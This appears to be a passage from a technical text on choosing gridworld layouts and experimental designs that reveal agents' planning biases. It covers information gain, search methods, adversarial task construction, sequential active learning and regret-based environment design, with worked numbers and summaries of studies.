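The calculations for the worked layout treated α, k and the values of V and D as known. They rarely are. If the observer needs them to predict paths but has no interest in them, they are nuisance parameters. Rainforth and colleagues define the information gain for the quantity of interest alone, even when the underlying model contains others. The designer first averages each type's path probabilities over the nuisance parameters φ,

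P(τ | type) = ∫ P(τ | type, φ) p(φ | type) dφ,

and then puts the averaged probabilities into the same formula as before. For a continuous parameter, the designer can approximate the integral with a grid of values or a random sample.

Suppose the agent on the worked layout either has α = 10 or makes no mistakes, and the observer considers the two equally likely. Averaging the two sets of path probabilities gives an expected gain of 1.51 bits about the agent's type. An observer told the noise level before each walk would gain 1.61 bits on average, the midpoint of the 1.22 and 2 bits expected at the two noise levels. Not knowing the noise level therefore reduces the expected gain by only 0.10 bits here, which is a minor problem.

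Uncertainty about rewards is more damaging. In an example with k = 1, no noise and D worth 4, the only question is whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. If V is worth 9, the two agents take different paths and the layout gives the full 1 bit. If V is equally likely to be any value from 5 to 12, the naive agent goes to D1, D2 or V depending on the value, and the sophisticated agent goes to D1 or takes one of the two routes to V. Some paths are now possible for both agents, so the expected gain is only 0.40 bits. Calculating the gain separately for each value of V and averaging would give 0.48 bits, which is too high because it assumes that the observer knows V when interpreting the path.

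Nuisance parameters can also push the observer towards a wrong answer. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) calls this negative interference and finds that it can be extremely large unless the observer estimates the nuisance parameters accurately. When the number of episodes is limited, using some to measure the noise or the value of V leaves fewer for testing the bias directly. A few plain forks may still be worth including on a grid because they help estimate these parameters, even though they score zero for information about bias.

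The observer also has to update beliefs about the agent's type and the value of V together after every episode. In the example with V between 5 and 12, a walk to D1 favours the sophisticated agent over the naive one by 1.8 to 1. If the agent walks to D1 ten times, the odds should still be 1.8 to 1, because V is the same on every walk and the later walks add no information. An observer who averages over V afresh for each walk would multiply the odds by 1.8 every time and reach more than 350 to 1, even if the agent were naive and V were 6.

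## Searching for better layouts by computer

A designer who can score any layout can let a computer look for better ones. The program makes small changes to a layout, calculates how much each version would reveal about the agent, and keeps the highest-scoring versions. The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Define the allowed edits, such as adding a wall, moving an end point, changing the size of a reward or changing the probability that a move slips.
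2. Generate candidates, either at random or by editing earlier layouts.
3. Discard any candidate with an end point that the agent can't reach, and keep only one of each set of equivalent layouts, such as mirror images.
4. Simulate every hypothesis on each remaining candidate, over the full range of its unknown parameters.
5. Score each candidate by expected information gain or another criterion.
6. Edit the best candidates and return to step 3 until the scores stop improving.

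The first step, choosing which edits to allow, takes no computing time, but a careless choice can make the search worthless. At α = 10, doubling every reward on the worked layout raises its expected information gain from 1.22 bits to 1.68, although the routes are unchanged. In the model, larger rewards act like a higher α, so a search with no limit on rewards would keep increasing them. Real people may not become more careful at the rate the model predicts, so the designer should set a maximum reward before the search.

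A program can easily generate candidate maps, but their number grows very quickly with map size. Suppose a six-by-six map must contain a start, one V and two identical copies of D. These four items have 706,860 possible arrangements, and each of the other 32 cells is either open or a wall. That makes about 3 × 10¹⁵ maps, or 3.8 × 10¹⁴ after removing rotations and reflections. A program that scored a million maps a second would need about 12 years to score them all. The same search on four-by-four maps would take 11 seconds.

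Checking that the agent can reach every end point takes little computation, because the program only has to spread out from the start and mark the cells it reaches. Recognising equivalent layouts saves far more time. On the worked layout, the four agents' choices depend only on the rewards and five distances: from S to J, from S to D1, from S to V by the detour, from J to D2 and from J to V. Two grids with the same five distances are equivalent for these agents, however their corridors bend. If each distance runs from 1 to 15 steps, there are 759,375 combinations, and the program can score them all in under a second. The designer then draws a grid for the best combination that the parity rule allows. This shortcut fails if some hypothesis depends on more than distance, such as one in which a walker with a false belief may learn something at a bend.

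Simulation usually takes most of the time. If an episode on a 36-cell grid can last 20 steps, the program calculates about 30,000 values for one discounting agent, one for each combination of cell, move, steps remaining and delay. With 400 combinations of agent type, k, α and reward values, it calculates about 12 million values for each layout.

When there are too many paths to list, the program can sample them. It draws an agent θ from the prior, simulates a walk τ, and records log₂[P(τ|θ)/P(τ)]. The average over many walks estimates the expected information gain. On the worked layout at α = 10, the recorded value has a standard deviation of about 1.1 bits, so the average of 1,000 walks has a standard error of about 0.03 bits, and 10,000 walks reduce this to 0.01. A search that picks the highest score favors layouts whose scores are too high by chance. Among 1,000 equally good layouts, each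 with a standard error of 0.03 bits, the highest score would be about 0.1 bits too high. The designer should therefore rescore the best layouts with new simulated walks.

### How a local search gets stuck

The simplest search makes one edit at a time and keeps it if the score rises. The table shows the results of such a search from the worked layout, with α = 10 and the same approximation as before. The short route and the detour form a loop, and its eastern side can move by one column in either direction.

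| Single edit | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.22 |
| Move V one cell east | 0.92 |
| Move V one cell west | 0.74 |
| Make the loop one column wider | 1.14 |
| Make the loop one column narrower | 0.96 |
| Move D1 one step closer to S | 1.08 |
| Move D1 one step further from S | 1.10 |
| Make the rewards at D1 and D2 an eighth smaller | 0.85 |
| Make the rewards at D1 and D2 an eighth larger | 1.18 |

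Every single edit lowers the score, so the search stops at the layout it started from, even though a better one is three edits away. Widening the loop lowers the score to 1.14 bits, moving V one cell east on the wider loop brings it back to 1.19, and then cutting the rewards at D1 and D2 by an eighth raises it to 1.25.

A program can find such layouts by restarting from many random maps or by accepting, early in the search, some edits that lower the score (simulated annealing). In this case the designer loses only 0.03 bits by stopping early, but the loss may be larger on another map.

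### Adjusting rewards and slips by gradient

Some edits change continuous quantities, such as the size of a reward. For these, a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each quantity, and use it to adjust them all together. This helps when there are many quantities to set. Melinscak and Bach point out that a full decision process needs a reward and a set of outcome probabilities for every move in every state.

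In *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior*, Yang, Leqi and colleagues (2019) used gradients to design small games that distinguish players with different attitudes to gains and losses. Each player has an exponent for gains, ξ₊, and one for losses, ξ₋. A reward of r feels like r to the power ξ₊, and a loss of r feels like a loss of r to the power ξ₋. Both exponents are 1 for the typical loss-neutral player. The gain-seeking player has ξ₊ = 1.2 and ξ₋ = 0.7, and the loss-averse player has these values swapped. To the loss-averse player, a reward of 5 feels like 3.1 and a loss of 3 feels like a loss of 3.7.

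One game is a path of six cells where the player can stay or move right. The other is a grid of three rows and six columns where the player can also move up. In the hand-made versions, a cell in the middle has a reward of −3 and one at the far end has a reward of 5. The penalty should deter loss-averse players but not gain-seeking ones.

On the hand-made path, however, all three types walked to the end, because under the planning rule a player who stays in a cell collects its reward again. This makes the last cell worth far more than a single 5. If the discount factor were 0.9, a loss-averse player about to step onto the penalty would weigh a loss of 3.7 against later rewards worth 22.5.

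**The variational bound.** To improve on these games, Yang and colleagues maximise the information that a trajectory X gives about the player's exponents Z:

I(Z; X) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|x)]

Here p(z|x) is the exact posterior, which is hard to calculate for continuous exponents. Let q(z|x) be any approximation to it, such as the output of a neural network. Adding and subtracting log q gives

I(Z; X) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|x)] + E[log (p(z|x)/q(z|x))].

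The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact posterior and the approximation. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(Z; X) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|x)]

H(Z) depends only on the prior, so the program raises the bound in two ways at once. It trains the network to infer players' exponents more accurately, and it changes the game to make the exponents easier to infer.

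The bound can lead a search to favor a worse layout if the network is poor. Without noise, the worked layout gives 2 bits about four equally likely agents. If the network assigned a probability of only one half to the right agent after every path, the bound would be 2 + log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A layout that gives 1.5 bits would score higher if the network had learned to interpret it perfectly.

Yang and colleagues' network processes the trajectory one move at a time. A choice between separate moves has no gradient, so during training they replace it with a smooth mixture of the moves, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. In some games they also learn, for each cell, the probability that a move to the right fails and leaves the player in place. A move that always fails has the same effect as one blocked by a wall, so a gradient search could in principle place walls too. The designer would have to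 round the final probabilities to 0 or 1 and score the resulting map again.

To evaluate the learned games, Yang and colleagues simulated 1,000 players to train a classifier and another 100 to test it. Random guessing would identify a third of the players' types correctly.

| Game | Hand-made rewards | Learned rewards | Learned rewards and slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 1 × 6 | 44% | 68% | 69% |
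| Grid, 3 × 6 | 48% | 66% | 82% |

Learning the rewards greatly improved both games. Learning the slip probabilities added almost nothing on the path but 16 points on the grid, where the three types could take separate routes. Loss-averse players moved up at the start and then stayed there. Loss-neutral players explored the bottom row, while gain-seeking players moved up early and explored the middle row, which had both high rewards and some of the lowest.

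The learned path resembled the hand-made one, with small extra rewards near the start. Loss-averse players stopped to collect them, but loss aversion may not be the reason. With these exponents, a reward of 0.5 feels like 0.62 to a loss-averse player and 0.44 to a gain-seeking one. A reward of 5 feels 5 times as large as the small reward to the first player and 16 times as large to the second, so the loss-averse player has more reason to settle for the small reward even if the path contains no penalty. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Game Design for Eliciting Distinguishable Behavior* (2019), one reviewer suspected that some of the results came from the curvature these exponents create and not from loss aversion itself. A search that maximises the separation between models may find a different distinction from the one the designer intended.

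The same reviewer asked how loss-averse players who never go right could know that the rewards there are poor. In the model, every player knows the whole map from the start. Two reviewers wanted better evidence about the hand-made baseline. Yang and colleagues report that other hand-made rewards gave similar results and that random rewards did worse.

Yang and colleagues then made the simulated players more erratic. At the highest noise level, a player who would otherwise choose one of two moves 90 per cent of the time chooses it 71 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the best learned grid fell from 82 per cent to 73 per cent. Accuracy on the hand-made path rose from 44 per cent to 48 per cent, which could be due to chance. The learned grid still led by 25 points.

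Changing the prior was meant to help, but it reduced accuracy on that grid slightly more. In the main runs, each exponent could take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. In another set of runs, Yang and colleagues included only players with one exponent below 1 and the other above 1, which seemed closer to the types in the test. On the best grid, the optimisation loss (lower is better) fell from 0.078 to 0.036, but accuracy also fell, from 82 per cent to 71 per cent. Accuracy on the other three learned games changed by two points or less.

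Yang and colleagues suggest that the game overfitted the narrower prior. That prior consists of one square for gain-seeking players and one for loss-averse players, which touch only at the loss-neutral point (1, 1). About half of the loss-neutral players in the test lie outside both squares. If the loss is the squared error in the two exponents, as the reported values suggest, a game that showed only which square a player came from would reduce it from 0.167 to 0.042. The search could therefore do well without giving loss-neutral players a distinct path, and they no longer had one in the simulated trajectories. The two losses also can't be compared as measures of information, because the narrower prior starts with one bit less uncertainty.

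The same thing could happen on the worked layout. If the prior contained only strongly biased and unbiased agents, a search might find a map that separates those two groups perfectly but sends every mildly biased agent along a path that one of the groups also takes.

### Simulated players and fewer trials

Rafferty, Zaharia and Griffiths (2014), in *Optimally designing games for behavioural research*, developed an earlier method to replace the trial and error usual in game design. The designer starts with a basic idea for a game and a cognitive model with unknown parameters. The design variables might be point values or which items are available where. A program simulates players with different parameter values, estimates how much their moves would reveal about those values, and refines the game to increase the expected information gain.

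The simulated players have to plan, because a move in a game rarely has a single cause. In a game about learning a rule, for example, a player may pick up an object because they think it fits the rule or because it is nearby. Rafferty and colleagues use a Markov decision process to account for both reasons. In the talk abstract *Optimal game design for behavioral research and educational assessment*, Rafferty reports that the method could predict which concept-learning games would give better estimates. The best games needed half as many players for the same precision.

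Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, focus on reducing the computation the search needs. They study a game with two possible states. The first player knows the state and can either stop, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or go on, in which case the second player has to choose left or right without knowing the state. The designer sets the largest payoff, A, and the probability of the first state, π.

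Even this small game had too many possibilities to score them all. With 20 values for each setting, there were 400 designs, and the behavioural models had 56,644 combinations of unknown parameters. Five pairs of players could produce about 3.5 × 10¹³ different datasets over three rounds. Scoring every combination of design, parameters and dataset would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ likelihood calculations. A simpler version with two players took about 72 hours on a computing cluster.

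Balietti and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets for each design they tested instead of listing every possible dataset, and found that any number above 1,000 was enough to locate the best design. They also tested only some of the designs. After a few evenly spread trials, a Gaussian process estimates the scores of untested designs from the scores of similar ones, with a margin of error for each estimate. The search then alternates between testing the design with the highest plausible score and testing the design whose score is most uncertain in a region that still looks promising. It ends when further trials barely change the estimated ranking. The calculation took less than an hour on a laptop. Testing designs on a regular grid of values took longer than this search to find the best one, and did worse even than choosing designs at random.

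Both changes need adjustment for gridworlds. Balietti and colleagues estimate a dataset's likelihood from how often it appears in the simulations. If a map allows millions of paths, almost every simulated path will be unique, and even identical hypotheses will seem to predict different behaviour. The designer should instead calculate each sampled path's probability from the softmax rule. A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs have similar scores, which is reasonable for small changes in a reward, but adding one wall can reroute every agent and change the score sharply.

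To find out whether experienced researchers would have chosen the same design as the program, Balietti and colleagues invited 811 of them to suggest values for A and π, and 55 completed the survey. The most common suggestion was A = 6 and π = 0.5. The program also chose π = 0.5, but it set A close to 2, the lowest value allowed, which made the experiment much cheaper. The published version, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2025), reports that in experiments with real participants, the program's design needed significantly less data to distinguish the models than the experts' design did.

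Of the three original models, one based on game-theoretic equilibrium fitted the participants' behaviour best overall, but another fitted best at A = 6. Balietti and colleagues then added a model in which people learn from rewards. It explained the data better than all three, which the search could not have revealed.

### Training a network to predict the score

The exact score takes a lot of computation when each simulated dataset needs a slow posterior calculation. For the decision trees in the previous section, Dubey and colleagues say the total computation is proportional to the product of the number of designs, the number of parameter settings, the number of simulated datasets and the computation needed for one posterior.

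They trained a neural network to do this work. Its input is a description of the tree and a set of simulated trajectories, and its training examples include the exact posterior for each set. One output approximates the posterior, and the other predicts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. Averaging the second output over many simulated datasets estimates the tree's expected information gain.

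The network learned the score more easily than the posterior. When the task was to infer planning horizon and memory together, it ranked all four trees correctly in each of five training runs, but it identified the right combination of horizon and memory only 41 per cent of the time, while exact inference averaged 63 per cent. When Dubey and colleagues trained the network to infer horizon alone, without the score, and then calculated the score from the approximate posterior, a four-level tree usually scored higher than the better six-level one. Training on the score directly is therefore better for a designer who wants only a ranking.

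The much simpler method of ranking the four trees by size also ordered them perfectly, as did ranking them by average number of clicks. The trees differed only in depth, and a deeper tree gives the agent more decisions, each of which provides some evidence. In the comparison of eight trees, which also varied in number of branches, the network's rank correlation with the exact scores was 0.95, while sorting by depth and then by number of branches gives 0.98.

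Size is a poor guide to a gridworld's score because adding cells can remove a useful decision. For example, widening the loop on the worked layout lowers the score because the sophisticated agent no longer finds the detour worthwhile. A learned score might therefore be more useful on gridworlds, but Dubey and colleagues haven't shown that it works there. They tested the network on new trajectories from the same trees used for training, so its accuracy on unfamiliar designs is unknown. Training also required 1,200 exact posteriors for the eight trees, twice as many as scoring them directly, so the network saves time only if the designer then uses it for many more layouts or datasets.

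### Looking for tasks on which a model fails

All these searches separate hypotheses already on a list, so they may never produce behaviour that shows the list is incomplete, as it was in Balietti and colleagues' experiment. In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) propose a search designed to reveal such gaps. They fit a model to people's behaviour so far, find the task on which the model performs furthest below an ideal learner, and run that task with new participants. They then refit the model to all the data and repeat.

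The participants tried to predict the next symbol in a sequence of 50 zeros and ones. Two hidden states produced the symbols, and four probabilities defined each task. The behavioural model was a small neural network. The study had 1,400 participants, 100 on each of 14 tasks: a starting task with independent symbols, five tasks chosen by the adversarial method, and eight chosen at random.

The first adversarial task alternated almost perfectly between zeros and ones, so anyone who just predicts the more common symbol does badly on it. Later tasks included long runs with rare switches, and sequences in which one symbol appeared rarely. The fifth task was a mirror image of the second, which suggests that the search had stopped finding anything new.

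Godara and colleagues compared the resulting models by their worst-case error on tasks they were not trained on. The adversarial model had a smaller error than the models trained on random tasks at every number of training tasks. It also matched people's choices more closely on two further sequences, even though the random-task model had more training data.

The comparison somewhat favours the adversarial method. The models trained on random tasks were tested on tasks that the search had chosen for their difficulty, whereas the adversarial model was tested on the random ones. The comparison also included only one adversarial series, and the ten random training sets all came from the same eight tasks.

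A more serious weakness for studying biases is that the method assumes people are well adapted to the tasks. On the worked layout, an ideal agent with the V-lover's values receives 9 at V, while a naive agent receives 4 at D2. A correct model of the naive agent would fall 5 short of the ideal, so the search would keep selecting layouts like this one even though the model needed no correction. The useful evidence is a difference between the model's predictions and people's behavior. In Godara and colleagues' experiment, people did better than the model predicted on every adversarial task, and the gap had almost disappeared by the last one. A designer studying biases could instead choose layouts on which two models predict different paths despite fitting the existing data equally well.

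### Making paths part early

Goal recognition design aims to reveal an agent's destination as early as possible. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, score a map by its "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of moves an agent can make along a shortest path to one goal while its path is still consistent with another goal. The designer lowers this number by blocking moves, without lengthening the shortest path to any goal.

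In the worked layout, the shortest paths to V and D2 share their first five moves, as far as J, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 5. A wall between J and V would reduce it to zero, because the shortest path to V would become the detour, which separates from the other two paths at the first move. Keren and colleagues' rule forbids this wall because it lengthens the shortest path to V from 9 steps to 11. The wall would also make the bias undetectable, because the naive agent would take the same path as the V-lover.

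Revealing a goal early and exposing a temptation require different maps. If the routes separate at the start, the observer learns the destination sooner but may never see a naive agent change its plan. Keren and colleagues later allowed for agents whose paths are somewhat worse than the best one, which covers wrong turns and detours but not preferences that change on the way.

### Choosing a search method

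The best method depends mainly on how many layouts are possible and how long each one takes to score.

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few million layouts, with quick exact scores | Enumeration | The chosen family of layouts may exclude better ones |
| Too many wall arrangements to list, with quick scores | Local search from many starting maps | It may stop before reaching a better layout |
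| A few continuous settings, with slow simulation | Gaussian process search | Similar settings may have very different scores |
| Many rewards or slip probabilities, with a differentiable planner | Gradients | The layout may fit the assumed prior too closely |
| Many related layouts, with slow posterior calculations | Learned score | The network may be wrong about unfamiliar layouts |

For a map like the worked layout, enumerating the distances is the natural first step. Local search becomes useful when the exact position of the walls matters, for example because a bend hides an end point. A learned score is worth training only if it beats a simple rule, such as one based on the number of decisions, on layouts outside its training data.

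## Choosing the next layout from what has been seen

The searches described so far choose a layout before the agent has taken a step. After the first walk, some explanations have become unlikely, and a layout that separates them from the rest is no longer worth showing. In active learning, the observer uses earlier observations to choose the next one. On a grid, this means repeatedly choosing a layout, watching the agent's walk, and updating how likely each explanation is.

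1. Give every combination of type, rewards, k and α a starting probability.
2. Calculate the expected information gain of every available layout under the current probabilities.
3. Show the agent the layout with the highest score and record its trajectory.
4. Update the probability of every combination by Bayes' rule.
5. Return to step 2, unless a stopping rule applies.

If Pₜ stands for the probabilities after t walks and Lₜ for the layout of walk t, steps 4 and 2 are

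Pₜ(θ) ∝ P(τₜ | θ, Lₜ) · Pₜ₋₁(θ)

Lₜ₊₁ = the layout L with the highest EIG(L) under Pₜ.

Step 4 needs no correction for the observer having picked the layout, because that choice depends only on earlier walks, which the observer has already counted. The step does assume that the agent stays the same from walk to walk, so it fails for people who learn during a session.

### Two simple maps in turn

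Suppose the observer considers six equally likely types of agent. Three are V-lovers, who value V at 9 and D at 4, and three are D-lovers, with these values swapped. Each group has one consistent, one naive and one sophisticated type. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The discounting, noise (α = 10) and approximation method are the same as for the worked layout.

The first map is the plain fork, with V and D each five steps from the start. The second is a temptation map, made by removing D1 from the worked layout. Suppose the walker is a naive V-lover who goes to V on the fork and stops at D2 on the temptation map.

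| Type | At the start | After V on the fork | After D2 on the temptation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-lover, consistent | 16.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| V-lover, naive | 16.7% | 33.3% | 85.0% |
| V-lover, sophisticated | 16.7% | 33.3% | 14.9% |
| All three D-lovers | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The walker's choice at the fork shows which end point the walker values more, but it fits all three planners equally well. The temptation map then distinguishes between the planners. If the walker had gone to D on the fork, the observer would have swapped V and D on the second map, making D the distant goal and V the temptation.

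Without the fork, the same stop at D2 would have been misleading. All three D-lovers go to D2 on the temptation map, so the naive V-lover's probability would have risen only to 19 per cent. A second stop there would have lowered it to 15 per cent, because the D-lovers stop at D2 on almost every walk, while the naive V-lover does so on only 72 per cent.

The next table averages over all six types and compares this plan with others, including the full worked layout shown twice.

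| Plan for two walks | First walk (bits) | Second walk (bits) | Total (bits) | Total without noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked layout both times | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 1.79 |
| Fork, then the temptation map with V as the goal in every case | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Worked layout, then whichever map scores highest | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.58 |
| Fork, then the temptation map with the preferred end point as the goal | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2.58 |

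The second and fourth plans both start with the fork and continue with a temptation map. Using the first walk to choose which end point becomes the goal doubles the value of the second walk.

Repeating a layout reduces noise, but it can't separate explanations that predict the same choices on that layout. If the walker in the example stops at D2 on the temptation map a second time, the probability that the walker is a naive V-lover rises from 85 to 97 per cent, because each stop multiplies the odds of naive over sophisticated by 5.7. On the worked layout, the naive and sophisticated D-lovers both go to D1 with probability 0.895 and to D2 with probability 0.105, so even a thousand walks would not change their relative odds. The swapped temptation map can separate them on the first walk.

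### Looking more than one layout ahead

The loop is greedy, meaning it picks the best next layout without considering the one after that. In the example, it would start with the worked layout, which scores 1.10 bits, rather than the fork, which scores 1.00. It would finish with 1.88 bits, while starting with the fork gives 1.97. Starting with the fork does better because its result is almost free of error and the observer can use it to choose the second layout.

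*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) places greedy design between two other approaches. A batch design fixes all the experiments in advance and so ignores feedback. The full solution works backwards from the last experiment, as the sophisticated agent does from J, and allows for every possible result along the way. Greedy and batch designs simplify this problem and generally do worse than the full solution, which soon becomes impractical. With 100 layouts and four possible paths on each, there are 400 combinations of layout and path for one walk and 64 million sequences of them for three walks.

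*Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) gives a small example in which planning ahead helps. With only two measurements to make, the greedy method placed them less evenly than a learned strategy that knew how many remained, and it ended with less information. In *Nonmyopic and pseudo-nonmyopic approaches to optimal sequential design* (2020), however, looking one to three steps ahead improved the median efficiency of a 100-observation experiment by only 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. Over that many observations, a greedy designer has plenty of chances to recover from a poor start.

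There is also a theoretical reason to expect greedy choice to do fairly well. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) notes that if the walks are independent once the type is known, information gain has diminishing returns, meaning that a layout never adds more to a larger set of layouts than to a smaller one. By a standard theorem, greedy selection then achieves at least 63 per cent of the gain of the best set of the same size. This guarantee applies to sets fixed in advance, so it doesn't count what an observer gains by choosing each layout after seeing the earlier walks.

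*BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) describes a form of lookahead that needs less computation. It plans the best batch for the remaining experiments and uses that batch to choose the next one. In the example, this would still miss the fork, because a batch plan doesn't count how the fork improves the choice that follows. The best fixed pair is the worked layout with the swapped temptation map, at 1.74 bits.

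For a short session with a known number of walks, the observer should compare two-step plans like those in the table. Greedy choice is more practical when that number is uncertain. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recommends it for this flexibility and for its simplicity.

### Choosing maps by regret

Expected information gain treats every uncertainty as equally worth removing. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose maps by how much the observer's uncertainty about the reward could cost. They imagine a helper who has to act for the demonstrator. On a map M, the helper follows a policy π, and its loss under a reward function R is the best achievable value minus the value of π. The Bayesian regret is the average loss over the reward functions the observer still finds plausible. The observer then picks

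max over M of [ min over π of E_R( V*(R, M) − V(π; R, M) ) ].

The inner minimum selects the helper policy with the lowest expected regret across the possible reward functions, and the outer maximum selects the map where this regret is largest. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the one that is optimal for the average reward function R̄. The regret of a map is therefore E_R[V*(R, M)] − V*(R̄, M).

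Suppose the observer thinks a V-lover and a D-lover are equally likely. Ignoring discounting, both end points have an average reward of 6.5, so the helper gets 6.5 on the fork. A helper who knew the reward would get 9, so the regret is 2.5. If a wall sealed off D, the helper would go to V whatever it believed, and the regret would be zero. The criterion therefore avoids maps that leave the demonstrator no choice, and gives no weight to uncertainty about cells that no good route would visit. If the regret is zero on every map, the policy that is optimal for R̄ is optimal on all of them.

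One test had 50 states with 15 versions of the moves available in each, which makes about 6 × 10⁵⁸ possible maps, far too many to search one by one. When the versions can be chosen independently, the program goes through the states one at a time. In each state it finds the version with the largest gap between the average value of the plausible reward functions and the value of R̄, using the current values of the neighbouring states. It then updates all the values and repeats the sweep until they settle. Each sweep compares only 750 versions. On a grid, choosing each cell's moves independently could produce one-way walls, so a designer would have to rule these out. When the versions can't be chosen independently, the program samples some maps, computes the best policies on each and keeps the map with the highest regret.

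The main maze test had three goal squares worth 1 and several lava squares worth −1. The observer could add or move obstacles and saw two simulated walks on each maze. After three mazes, the method had located all the goals and the lava strips. On a second maze it found all three goals but only some of the lava. An observer who kept the first maze learned only about the nearest goal, since the demonstrator had no reason to go to another. Mazes with randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal every goal, and some had no solution. These mazes are examples from individual runs, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

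Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. This version replaces the full set of probabilities with separate estimates of the reward. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations, either in one environment or spread over five or ten. The table shows how well the learned rewards performed in ten new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

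| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing by regret clearly beat random choice on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two, where the differences are within the margin of error. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the improvement over a single environment came entirely from using varied environments. The maze comparison slightly favours choosing by regret, because the set included an environment in which the agent could not move at all. Choosing by regret consistently avoided that environment, but random choice could select it. With more demonstrations in the continuous maze, the learner that chose its environments improved until it had about 25, while the learner with a single environment barely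 improved.

The version for small mazes assumes that the demonstrator is a softmax agent that plans consistently with a known discount factor. The observer can infer the noise level along with the reward, but the model does not include temptation, false beliefs or misjudged risks. All the demonstrators were simulated. To infer a bias as well, the observer would have to replace the reward function R with a full description θ that includes the type of planner, and calculate the probability of each walk under that planner.

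That change alone would not be enough, because regret depends only on rewards. Once the observer has learned from the fork that the walker is a V-lover, the three remaining types have the same reward function and the regret is close to zero on every map, so the observer would have no reason to show the temptation map. The observer would have to choose maps by the information they give about the type, or by the regret of a decision that depends on the type, such as whether to leave a donut stall beside the route of someone who wants to reach the Cafe.

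### The assumed noise level affects the choice of map

The observer uses the assumed noise level both to score the layouts and to interpret the walks. In the six-type example, an observer who assumes that agents never make mistakes scores the temptation map at 1.25 bits and the fork at 1.00 bits, and so prefers the temptation map. If the observer instead assumes α = 5, the scores are 0.84 and 0.92 bits, and it prefers the fork.

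Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this effect on small grids whose coloured cells carry unknown rewards. Their observer could ask a person to demonstrate a route, to choose between two routes, or to say when a robot should stop. Demonstrations were the most informative when people made few mistakes, but comparisons were the most informative when people made many. A person who makes many mistakes can demonstrate any of a large number of routes, many of which reveal little about the reward, while the observer can select two routes whose comparison is informative.

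Ghosal and colleagues then gave the observer the correct noise level for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither. The correct level was particularly important for choosing questions when people were far more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, but it mattered more for interpreting answers when the default value overestimated people's reliability at everything.

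Overestimating α does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an agent chooses the worse of two options, which differ by one unit of utility. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 27 per cent if α = 1 but only 0.7 per cent if α = 5, so a single mistake can lead an observer who assumes the higher value to nearly rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this probability falls exponentially as the assumed α rises. If the agent is in fact optimal, assuming a low α keeps the true reward among the best-fitting ones and only makes the observer less confident.

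They used known-reward episodes, as described earlier, to estimate the noise level α from people's answers about four known rewards, with five answers for each. In a study with seven people, these estimates worked better than a default of 1, especially when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Estimating α also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to extreme rewards, but not with those who were over-optimistic about their chances. A model given the actual bias often did much better. Fitting α is therefore a useful precaution, but it can't replace including the bias among the hypotheses.

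### When a model can only be simulated

The loop needs the probability of every walk under every type. A softmax planner gives these probabilities directly, but some models of behaviour are programs that produce choices without giving their probabilities. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023) developed BOSMOS, a sequential method for such models, in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*.

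The method represents current beliefs with a large sample of models and parameter values. It scores possible designs by simulating responses from some of them, and looks for a design where responses vary a lot between models but little within each model. After the real response arrives, it gives more weight to models whose simulated responses are close to the real one. Aushev and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated participants for each of four tasks and report how often it identified the right model.

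In a demonstration with two easily separated models, BOSMOS identified each correctly at least 98 per cent of the time after two trials. With randomly chosen experiments, accuracy was only 82 and 87 per cent after 20 trials, even when the results were analysed with exact probabilities. On a memory task, choosing experiments carefully made little difference, but using exact probabilities helped a lot. After 20 trials, BOSMOS recognised one model 96 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent, while a method with exact probabilities reached 91 and 78 per cent.

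More data did not always improve model identification. On a signal detection task with two models, BOSMOS's average accuracy fell from about 77 per cent after one trial to 68 per cent after 20. Its accuracy rose from 77 to 92 per cent for one model but fell from 76 to 43 per cent for the other. Aushev and colleagues suggest that the models are hard to tell apart and that small approximation errors add up over trials.

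BOSMOS's main advantage is speed. It took less than a minute per trial, whereas a rival simulation-based method took about an hour on the slower tasks. An observer whose types are softmax planners on a small grid should still calculate the probabilities exactly.

### When to stop

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes two stopping rules. The observer stops under the first rule when no available experiment has an expected gain above a threshold ε, which represents the cost of one more trial, and under the second when the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold η.

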